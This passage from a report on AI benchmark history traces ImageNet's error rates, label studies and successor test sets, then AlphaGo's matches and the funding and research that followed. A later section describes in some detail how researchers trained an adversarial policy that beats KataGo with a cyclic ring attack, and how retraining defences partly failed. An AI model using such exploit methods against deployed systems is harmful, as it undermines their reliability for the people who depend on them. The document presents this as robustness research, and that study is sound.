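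ImageNet went online in 2009. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the ImageNet contest, reports that the collection held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The contest used 1,000 of the categories, including more than 120 breeds of dog. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then submitted guesses for 100,000 others whose labels the organisers kept secret.

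Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows a desk, a lamp and a keyboard. To avoid punishing a system for naming another object in the picture, the organisers allowed five guesses. If c_i1 to c_i5 are the guesses for photograph i, C_i is its official label and N is the number of photographs, the top-5 error is

e = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(c_ij, C_i)

where d is 0 when a guess matches the label and 1 when it does not. A photograph therefore counts as an error only if all five guesses miss. Top-1 error counts the first guess alone and is much higher.

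The table gives the winners among teams that used only the contest's own training data. The error rates come from Russakovsky and colleagues, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and the organisers' final slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The slides also give the number of entries, which grew partly because the organisers added other tasks.

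| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | a system with hand-designed features | 28.2% | 35 |
| 2011 | a system with hand-designed features | 26% | 15 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 115 |

### 2012: what AlexNet changed

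Before 2012 the leading entrants recognised objects in stages. A program used hand-designed formulas to pick out edges and textures, summarised them as a list of numbers, and passed the list to a classifier, the main part that learned from the photographs. This approach had nearly stopped improving, a pattern now called benchmark stagnation. In 2012 the three best teams behind AlexNet had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%, about the same as the previous year's winner.

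Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a convolutional neural network that learned all the stages together. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture or the previous layer's output and records how strongly each part matches them. The first layer's filters come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to larger and more specific patterns. Training compares the network's answer with the correct label and adjusts every filter slightly to reduce the error, so nobody has to decide in advance which patterns matter.

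Convolutional networks were not new, and Yann LeCun's had been reading bank cheques since the 1990s. The Toronto network was far larger, with about 60 million adjustable numbers in eight layers. In their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, its builders describe several choices that made it trainable:

- Its units compute max(0, x). Older networks used S-shaped functions that flatten out for large x, which weakens the signal that training depends on.
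- At each training step, the network ignored a random half of the units in its two largest layers. This technique, called dropout, keeps the network from memorising the training photographs through particular combinations of units.
- It trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs as well as the originals.
- The computation ran on two graphics cards made for video games, and took five or six days.

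Russakovsky and colleagues give much of the credit to the amount of training data, along with efficient code and graphics processors. That supports Li's original bet on a large dataset, since a network of this size would have memorised a small one. By 2014 all the top contestants relied on convolutional networks.

Companies quickly began hiring the contest's top researchers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton formed DNNresearch, a company with no products, and auctioned it. Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to the journalist Cade Metz, and the three went to work there in 2013. Matthew Zeiler, who won the 2013 contest, built the company Clarifai on that result and had raised $40 million by 2017. Google also hired the two Oxford researchers who came second in 2014 to work at DeepMind, a laboratory it had recently acquired. Koch and Peterson's publication counts turn sharply upwards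 in 2013, though Li and Krishna exaggerate when they write that almost every AI paper was about neural networks within a year.

These cases don't show how much of the spending ImageNet caused. Zeiler pointed out that neural networks had produced promising results in speech recognition shortly before, though he thought those results had attracted less public attention.

### 2015 to 2017: passing one person's score

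Russakovsky and colleagues wanted a human score for comparison, but hardly anyone knows all 1,000 categories. They built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the full list, with 13 example pictures for each category, and asked a person to choose five. One annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet's error on the same photographs was 6.8%. A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs and got 12.0% of 258 wrong.

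The 5.1% error rate became the widely quoted human level, although it is one person's score. In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and described it as the first published result to surpass humans on the challenge. The human score was measured on 1,500 photographs, so it has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and a lead of 0.16 points could easily be chance. The team also cautioned that the result did not show that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general.

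The careful annotator's errors came mostly from a lack of specialised knowledge. About 37% were confusions between similar breeds or species, and another 24% happened because the annotator did not realise that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet did well on dog breeds but failed on small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or toys, which gave the annotator almost no trouble. The human score would have been better if the organisers had chosen fewer animal categories.

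Later in 2015, ResNet beat the estimated human error rate by a clear margin. Adding layers to very deep networks had been making them less accurate, even on the training photographs, and ResNet solved this problem. In ResNet a block of layers computes x + F(x), where x is the block's input and F(x) is what the layers learn to add. If a block has nothing useful to add, F(x) can be zero and the input passes through unchanged. This design allowed a network of 152 layers. The 2016 winner's error rate was only 0.6 percentage points lower than ResNet's, and the 2017 winner's was another 0.7 points lower.

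The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues can measure how close the top teams' scores are. Park and colleagues list only four teams for 2017, so the table below uses the fourth-best team in place of the fifth-best. The test has 100,000 photographs, which gives an effective size of 316.

| Year | Best team's accuracy | Fourth-best | Saturation index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 83.6% | 72.9% | 0.00002 | very low |
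| 2014 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 0.62 | moderate |
| 2017 | 97.75% | 97.0% | 0.73 | high |

The index rises as expected, but the square root again matters a great deal. With all 100,000 photographs counted, the 2017 winner's lead of 0.23 points over the runner-up is more than three standard errors, so the contest could still rank its entrants. Accuracy had not reached its ceiling either, since Li and Krishna report a best top-5 error of 1.2% in 2022. The main reason to call the contest saturated in 2017 is how little error was left to remove.

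### Why the organisers stopped

Li and Krishna say that the challenge ended once its best models reached superhuman accuracy, 97.3% against about 95% for people. The 97.3% figure matches the best 2017 entry that used outside data, though the overall winner was slightly better. The University of Illinois' *Illinois IFP places second in ImageNet Challenge* gives the same reason for the ending. The organisers wrote on their page for the last workshop, ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), that it would focus on "unanswered questions and directions for the future".

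Alex Berg, one of the ImageNet challenge's organisers, recalled in 2017 that they had tried to retire one part of it in 2014. Companies including Google and Facebook objected because they liked having a single number to show how good their systems were. The best error was still above the human estimate when the organisers made this attempt.

The decision also closed tasks that were far from finished. In object detection, a system must find every object from 200 categories in an image and draw a box around each. The score is mean average precision, which rewards a system for finding the objects without raising false alarms. The winning score rose from 23% in 2013 to 66% in 2016 and 73% in 2017. Li and Deng passed the detection and localisation tasks to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. They said they did this to widen access to the data.

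### Where vision research went

Li and Deng's closing talk looked ahead to understanding scenes. One example was a photograph of a man weighing himself while someone behind him secretly presses a foot on the scale and others laugh. ImageNet rewards naming the people and the scale, but that does not explain the joke. Li and Deng's group had already built Visual Genome, which has 108,249 images, 1.8 million questions and answers, and 1.5 million labelled relationships between objects.

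Other work stayed closer to recognition. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues predicted that the next task would be segmentation, which assigns each pixel to an object, and noted that the new COCO dataset, with more than 328,000 images, was already a step in that direction. ImageNet made this shift easier because a network trained on its photographs already had useful filters, so researchers could adapt it to detection or segmentation with far fewer examples. By 2022, Li and Krishna write, almost every method in computer vision used models first trained on ImageNet, though medical imaging was a prominent exception.

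Ott and colleagues date notable advances in 3D vision from 2016, in image generation from 2017 and in few-shot learning from 2018 and 2019. In few-shot learning, a system learns a category from a handful of examples. Other researchers tried to avoid hand-made labels, since paying people to check millions of pictures is slow and expensive, and instead gathered images and their accompanying text from the internet. By 2022 models trained on this data performed as well as models trained on ImageNet.

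Robustness became a separate subject of research after researchers found adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give absurd answers, such as labeling a panda a bathtub. Networks also learned misleading associations. Wolves often appear in photographs with snow, so a network might treat snow as evidence of a wolf. Li and Krishna say that these problems moved the field away from focusing only on accuracy.

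Most of these changes began before the contest closed, so saturation can hardly have caused them. COCO appeared in 2014, Visual Genome in 2016 and the first paper on adversarial examples in 2013, the year after AlexNet. AlexNet's breakthrough is a better explanation, since it gave people a method for problems that had been out of reach and exposed weaknesses that nobody had seen before.

Image classification also continued to produce new best results "well into 2021", according to Ott and colleagues, who use ImageNet as their example of a benchmark with continuous growth. This was partly because researchers turned to the stricter top-1 score, which left more room for improvement. The best model of 2018 had a top-5 accuracy of 96% but a top-1 accuracy of only 83%, and the best top-1 accuracy had reached 91% by 2021. Researchers also used ImageNet to evaluate other kinds of work. Those studying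 learning without labels, for example, would train a network on the photographs with the labels hidden, then check how well a simple classifier could name the objects from what the network had learned. The community thus kept the test and added new problems around it, unlike IBM, which dropped chess.

### New photographs with the old method

If researchers tune their models on the same photographs for years, the scores may come to reflect those photographs more than general ability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test set. They collected 10,000 new photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site ImageNet had used, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on the new set.

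Every model's top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the 2013 winner, a loss of about five years of progress.

There are several possible reasons for such a drop. Chance is not one of them, because 10,000 photographs pin down a score to within about one point. Over-tuning is more plausible, and it makes a prediction. The newest models come from the longest series of experiments on the old photographs, so they should lose the most. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the best model 10.7. Across all the models, the new accuracy closely followed

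new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

in percent. A gain of one point on the old test therefore went with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly recover the old scores by choosing the easiest pictures from their pool. Later researchers traced the discrepancy to a statistical bias that the copying procedure had introduced by accident.

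This result supports both sides. The models kept their ranking, so years of competition had produced better models. But their absolute scores fell even on a careful attempt to copy the test, so a phrase like "human-level accuracy" is hard to rely on outside the original photographs.

### The same photographs with new labels

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, the set on which researchers usually report scores. The original workers had seen one proposed label at a time and said whether it fitted, so a worker shown only "passenger car" might accept it for a school bus. Beyer and colleagues used the predictions of several models to draw up candidate labels for each photograph. The models disagreed with the original label on 24,889 photographs, and for each of these, five people judged the candidates side by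 side. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

For the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 of a point on the new labels. For the stronger half, it corresponded to only 0.51 of a point. Some recent models agreed with the new labels better than the original labels did.

Part of the recent progress came from models learning patterns in how ImageNet was labelled, which helped them predict which of several correct answers would be the official label. Most photographs in the "desktop computer" category, for example, also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A model that chose at random among the correct answers would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time.

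Beyer and colleagues seem to contradict Recht and colleagues, who found no diminishing returns, but the two experiments test different things. Recht and colleagues repeated the labelling procedure on new photographs, so a model that had learned patterns specific to that procedure would benefit on both tests. Their result is evidence against memorisation of particular photographs, but it leaves open whether models had adapted to the way people produced the labels. Beyer and colleagues also included newer models, whose further gains depended more on the remaining errors.

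Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published the most thorough relabelling, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, in August 2026. They trained seven annotators, gave them suggestions from AI models and had them draw a box around each noticeable object. The team found that about 12% of the original validation labels were wrong. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In 2014 the organisers had estimated that 99.7% of the labels were correct, partly by inspecting the photographs that GoogLeNet or the human annotator had got wrong. That method would miss a wrong label that matched one of their five guesses.

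| Model | Original labels | New labels | Photographs with one object and a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, a general AI model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

The first two columns of scores exclude photographs that contain none of the categories. EVA-02 scores much higher than GPT-5.4 overall but lower in the last column, which fits the explanation that models trained on ImageNet have partly learned its mistakes. Volkov and colleagues report that top-1 accuracy is still the most common measure in visual recognition, and that most researchers still use the 2012 labels. Better labels have been available since 2020, so the field has clearly been complacent about the test, even though its own researchers exposed the errors.

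### Transfer to other pictures

For most users, a gain on ImageNet matters only if it carries over to their own pictures. Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le tested this in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019) with 16 networks and 12 other image-classification datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 when they kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output, and 0.96 when they continued training the whole network on the new data. On two small datasets of closely related categories, however, pretraining on ImageNet brought little benefit over training from scratch.

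Alex Fang, Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt got a less encouraging result in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (2023). They chose six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras or classifying satellite images. Their models ranged from 57% to 83% accuracy on ImageNet. On several of the datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. In some cases, varying the training pictures helped when a newer network design did not.

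The choice of datasets probably explains most of the difference. Many of the 12 in the earlier study consist of ordinary web photographs, much like ImageNet's own. Together, the two studies suggest that progress on ImageNet carried over to similar pictures but not reliably to specialised ones. Models can also struggle with everyday objects. In 2019 researchers from MIT and IBM released ObjectNet, a set of pictures of objects in unusual positions and from odd angles, and leading models performed noticeably worse on it, as MIT's *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models* (2019) reported.

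### Harder tests made from the leftovers

One way to replace a saturated test is to keep only the examples that current models get wrong. Several successors to ImageNet began this way, on the assumption that a picture every model gets wrong must be hard. But a model is also marked wrong when the official label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often wrong labels explain these failures.

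Guo took 66 classifiers that had trained on ImageNet labels and looked for validation photographs that all of them got wrong. There were 1,892, or 3.8% of the total. By the labels of Volkov and colleagues, 61% of these had a wrong original label, against 11.1% in the whole set. Two quantities are enough to see why. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of photographs that defeat every model, and c is the share of mislabelled photographs that do so, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

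θ = πc / f

Guo's figures imply that about 21% of mislabelled photographs end up in the harder test, compared with about 1.7% of correctly labelled ones, roughly a twelvefold difference. Only 11% of the photographs in the harder test were what a benchmark builder would want, a correctly labelled picture of a single object that no model could name.

ImageNet-Hard, a 2023 test that used a filter of this kind, has the problem. About 32% of the pictures it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A, from 2021, does not seem to have the problem. An estimated 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. After the filtering, people selected clear pictures of single objects for it. Guo also rescored models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard with corrected answers. The best model's accuracy changed by about one point, and no model in the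 top ten moved more than two places.

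## Go, 2016 onwards: government money and a laboratory's change of subject

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government promised 1 trillion won for AI research. DeepMind left competitive Go in May 2017 and moved its team to scientific problems. In 2022, researchers elsewhere found that programs like AlphaGo lose to a trick that a good amateur can learn.

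### Why chess methods failed at Go

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. White, who moves second, gets a few extra points, called komi.

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, so even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work of a minimax search by about 16, compared with 6 in chess. A 12-ply search that takes a minute in chess would take about eight weeks in Go.

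The lack of a rule for scoring positions was a worse problem. Go has nothing like the material count in chess. All stones are worth the same, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight still dozens of moves away, so nobody managed to write a quick and reliable formula.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom and others found a way round this with Monte Carlo tree search. The program estimates how good a position is by repeatedly playing random moves from it to the end of the game and counting the wins. It spends more time on moves that have done well so far. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs but still needed a head start of several stones against professionals.

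### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search, and AlphaZero later used a single network for both jobs. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a set of notes from a Cornell course on reinforcement learning, describes the program as a combination of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to students.

The policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind used this stronger copy to generate training games but used the human-like version for the search. The human-like version worked better there because it spread probability over a wider range of moves.

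The value network predicts who will win, which gave Go the scoring rule it had lacked. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, because positions from the same game are so alike that an earlier version trained on them had memorised the results.

Monte Carlo tree search joins the two. For each move a, the program stores how often it has tried the move, n(a), and the average result, Q(a), from −1 to +1. If P(a) is the policy network's probability and N is the total number of tries, the program next follows the move with the highest value of

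Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. Here is an example after 100 tries, with c = 1:

| Move | P | Tries | Average result | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

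The program follows B, although the policy network gives A a higher probability, and will soon return to C. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's prediction with the result of one fast playout, then updates Q for every move on the path. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The search can therefore choose a move that the network predicts a human would be unlikely to play. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee astonished the commentators. Dean recounts that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

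| Date | Version | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| Around New Year 2017 | AlphaGo Master | leading professionals, fast online games | 60–0 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 |
| October 2017 (published) | AlphaGo Zero | the version that beat Lee | 100–0 |
| October 2017 (published) | AlphaGo Zero, after longer training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |

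By 2017, games against people could no longer measure progress in Go programs, because the strongest programs would beat almost any human almost every time. Master had won all 60 of its online games against human players, yet AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by a margin that corresponds to about 360 Elo points.

The win over Lee, by contrast, was a breakthrough. Before AlphaGo, experts had expected a program to need at least another decade to beat a professional, according to *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune. Governments reacted much as companies had reacted to AlexNet.

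### South Korea's trillion won

The match took place in Seoul, and the country followed it closely. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes a Go correspondent on the gloom after one of the defeats: "Many people drank alcohol." On 17 March the government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won on AI research by 2020. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that part of the money would support a research institute that several companies were founding near Seoul.

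Most of that trillion won was not new money. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of investment priorities from later in 2016, Lee Dong-wook of the state's institute for evaluating research spending added up what the government was already on course to spend. The 2016 budget for AI and related fields was 135.2 billion won, and with expected growth, spending over the five years would total 744.1 billion. That left about 260 billion won of new money, a quarter of the headline figure.

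The baseline of 744 billion won depends on a broad definition of AI and includes 254 billion for brain science. Machine learning, the method behind AlphaGo, got only 2.9 billion in 2016, about 2% of that year's budget, although the experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed ranked it as the most important core technology. The new money did not have to go to machine learning, but if all of it had, the change would have been enormous. Lee recommended spending it on machine learning, brain-like chips and combinations of AI with other fields. But the study also describes fierce competition for the grants, with some applicants relabelling existing projects as AI.

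Officials had also been planning before the match. Oh, Yoon and colleagues delivered *Proposal on National Competitiveness Elevation and Business Innovation Plan for Artificial Intelligence* (2015) to the president's science advisory council in December 2015, after four months of work and before the public knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published during the Lee match, describes ministries speeding up their work on AI, including one that planned to raise yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won. Kim Yongjoo reported for the same newspaper that the information-technology strategy that followed in May relied partly on language and vision software that state institutes were already developing.

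AlphaGo probably brought forward and enlarged a plan that was already in preparation. In August 2016 the government added an AI project worth 768 billion won to its list of national strategic projects. The companies' institute opened in October and a wider plan followed in December, according to a chronology by SPRi, a South Korean software-policy institute.

The effect of the trillion won is harder to judge. Parliament impeached President Park Geun-hye in December 2016, and in 2018 the next government announced its own five-year AI programme, worth 2.2 trillion won, before the first had ended. Analysts cited by the South China Morning Post still judged South Korean developers to be far behind those in China and the United States. MLex's *South Korea to sharply increase AI, future-tech funding in 2027* (2026) reports that the science ministry alone plans to spend 9.4 trillion won on AI in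 2027, about 47 times the yearly average of the 2016 promise. Little of that increase can be due to the Go match, after a decade of other developments in AI.

### Did AlphaGo prompt China's plan?

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many accounts trace the plan to Ke Jie's defeat that May. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, stresses in his book *AI Superpowers* that the plan came out less than two months after Ke resigned his last game.

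The most direct evidence comes from two professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*, they told the New York Times anonymously that the Go defeats played a role in the plan. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) describes a "Sputnik moment", but it also relies on the New York Times for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Axios adds that Beijing had blocked live coverage of Ke's games, which suggests that officials cared about the result.

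The argument from timing is weak. The English translation of the Chinese State Council's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) dates the plan's completion to 8 July, only six weeks after Ke's last game. The plan covers subjects from voice recognition to Arctic robots and military uses, and because ministries had to agree on all of it, they are unlikely to have started from nothing in late May. Its term "AI 2.0" had already appeared, for instance in an article Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published in December 2016.

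*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explains China's 2017 AI plan without mentioning Go. Creemers places it in a long tradition of central planning, in which the party looks to science and technology to fix low productivity and weak government. Triolo and Webster emphasise the role of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and used the plan to tie AI to almost every programme it ran. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) reports that China's technology giants invested heavily well before the government set targets, and the search company Baidu had hired the prominent researcher Andrew Ng in 2014. Kai-Fu Lee credits the plan with drawing in venture capital, since China received 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, but the plan did not exist for the first half of that year.

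The 2016 match is more likely than Ke's to have influenced China's national AI plan. It left 16 months for drafting, and by the end of that March Chinese researchers had held a forum on AlphaGo and announced a team to challenge it. In May 2016 several Chinese ministries issued a three-year action plan for AI. But other governments were making similar plans. The United States published an AI research strategy in October 2016, although it had no Go champion. China would very likely have written a national plan anyway. The matches may have made it more urgent and easier to justify to other officials, and the two professors may have meant no more than that.

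### DeepMind changes the subject

On 27 May 2017, the day of Ke's third defeat, DeepMind's chief executive and AlphaGo's lead researcher announced that the program had played its last match (Hassabis and Silver, 2017, *AlphaGo's next move*). They called the event "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program". They said the team would now develop general algorithms for scientific problems, such as curing diseases, reducing energy use and finding new materials.

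DeepMind left Go much as IBM had left chess, but it shared more of its work. It published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, a teaching tool, and a paper on the improved method. The paper was detailed enough for others to rebuild the program, though DeepMind never released AlphaGo itself.

As with ImageNet, the breakthrough prompted researchers to move to other problems before the formal end was announced. DeepMind started its protein project, AlphaFold, in the months after the Lee match, and said in November 2016 that it would work on the video game StarCraft II.

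### What the later projects took from Go

AlphaGo Zero was simpler than its predecessors. It merged the policy and value networks into one, dropped the fast playouts and learned without human games. AlphaZero then applied this method to chess and shogi.

AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned a substitute for them, using three functions:

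s₀ = h(o)

(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

MuZero's first function, h, turns what the program observes, o, into a list of numbers, s₀. The second, g, takes such a list and a possible action, aₖ, and predicts the immediate reward, rₖ, and the next list. The third, f, predicts good moves, pₖ, and the eventual result, vₖ, from any list. The search runs as in AlphaZero, but through predicted lists instead of real positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games without being given their rules.

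These methods spread to problems outside games whose answers a computer could check. AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game and used AlphaZero's algorithm to play it. AlphaProof (2024) did the same for mathematical proofs, with a proof checker to verify each proof.

DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, used only part of AlphaGo's method. Like the original AlphaGo, it first imitated human games and then improved by playing, but it chose its actions without tree search. Unlike Go, StarCraft hides much of the map and runs in real time. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league that included "exploiters", agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. By late 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

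AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, and it uses neither tree search nor self-play. The 2018 version predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids and then adjusted the shape to fit them. Its successor learned from the roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had already determined in the laboratory. In 2020 it scored a median of 92 out of 100 in CASP, a contest held every two years on structures that are not yet public. Scores around 90 are comparable to laboratory results. David Silver and Laurent Sifre co-wrote both the first AlphaGo paper and the first AlphaFold paper.

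Google (2026), in a post for the tenth anniversary of the Lee match, said AlphaGo signalled that the basic techniques for tackling real scientific problems were in place. That is true of AlphaTensor and AlphaProof, but AlphaGo's contribution to AlphaFold, the company's best-known scientific success, was mainly confidence, staff and a reason for Google to keep paying. With AlphaFold, DeepMind moved to a problem that already had its own prominent test, which biologists had been running since 1994.

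### Kierulf's objection

Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go software SmartGo, responded on the day of DeepMind's announcement. In *Highest Possible Pinnacle?* (Kierulf, 2017), he called the company's reason for stopping "rubbish" and argued that AlphaGo could still try to win without komi, or give human players a head start in stones. DeepMind had said that the 2017 version needed a tenth of the previous year's computing power, and Kierulf asked whether AlphaGo could use ten times less again, or a thousand times less.

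Kierulf was happy for DeepMind to enter other fields but thought it a mistake to abandon Go as a testbed. He argued that Go has a measurable outcome and a program can generate its own data, so researchers can tell quickly whether a new learning algorithm is better. The same comparison is much harder in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

DeepMind did not abandon Go entirely, since AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero all played it, but others did much of the remaining work. Volunteers built Leela Zero from the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Facebook released ELF OpenGo in 2018. In 2019 David Wu introduced KataGo, which took about a fiftieth as much computation to train as comparable programs and could play with different komi and handicaps.

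Matches between people and programs have also continued. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, won a series against KataGo in July 2026. Without the match terms, such a result is weak evidence of relative strength, since a large enough handicap can make almost any two players even.

### A simple trick beats superhuman programs

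In November 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published a way to beat KataGo, by then the strongest open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how they kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary looks ahead much as AlphaZero does, but it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas AlphaZero uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves.

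The first adversary won on a technicality by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under rules that counted KataGo's unfinished territory against it. Many Go players dismissed this as a quirk of the scoring. The next adversary won by capturing stones. It builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board at once.

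This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings strong enough for superhuman play. It could still win when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Extra search probably did not remove the problem because the search depends on the network's evaluations. If the network rates every position along the way as safe, the program does not search deeply enough into the moves that would save the ring.

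Human amateurs could beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the cyclic attack and used it without a computer's help to win convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Each protected against some known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. After KataGo's developer updated the training again in February 2024, the researchers adapted an older adversary, which then won 56% of its games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The adapted adversary built a larger, oblong ring. Retraining had lowered the win rate and probably narrowed the range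 of attacks that worked, but it had not removed the basic weakness.

### Did the early exit delay the discovery?

More than five years passed between DeepMind's last match and the first attack on KataGo, and DeepMind's departure can explain only part of that gap. Strong programs that anyone could download and attack existed from 2018. The method of training an adversary against a fixed opponent dates from 2019, when Gleave and others used it on simulated robots that wrestled and played football. In 2020 Finbarr Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind, two of whom had worked on AlphaZero, published a similar method and tried it on several AlphaZero-style programs. The laboratory still had people working on worst-case weaknesses after it stopped competing.

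Further matches against professionals would probably not have exposed the flaw, because professionals try to play well and the cyclic attack depends on moves that would be bad against a competent human. Kierulf's proposed tests would not have exposed it either. Winning without komi, giving handicap stones and using less computation all measure strength in ordinary play, and KataGo was excellent at each of them.

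DeepMind might have found the weakness sooner if it had kept working on Go for a few more years and run exploiters against its programs, as it did in StarCraft. It had little reason to, because almost everyone regarded Go as solved. That belief explains the delay better than DeepMind's absence does, and it makes Go a clear case of complacency. Nobody outside DeepMind can check whether AlphaGo had the same weakness. However, the adversary trained against KataGo won some games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training against either. Both programs closely follow AlphaGo's published successors.

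## Conversation: the Turing test and its successors

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in AI in 1950. An annual contest began running a version of it in 1991, but no program passed under controlled conditions until large language models did in a study first circulated in 2025. By then the public had been using ChatGPT for more than two years. In vision and Go, investment surged at the time of the breakthrough, but in conversation it surged before a program had passed the test.

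### Turing's game and his prediction

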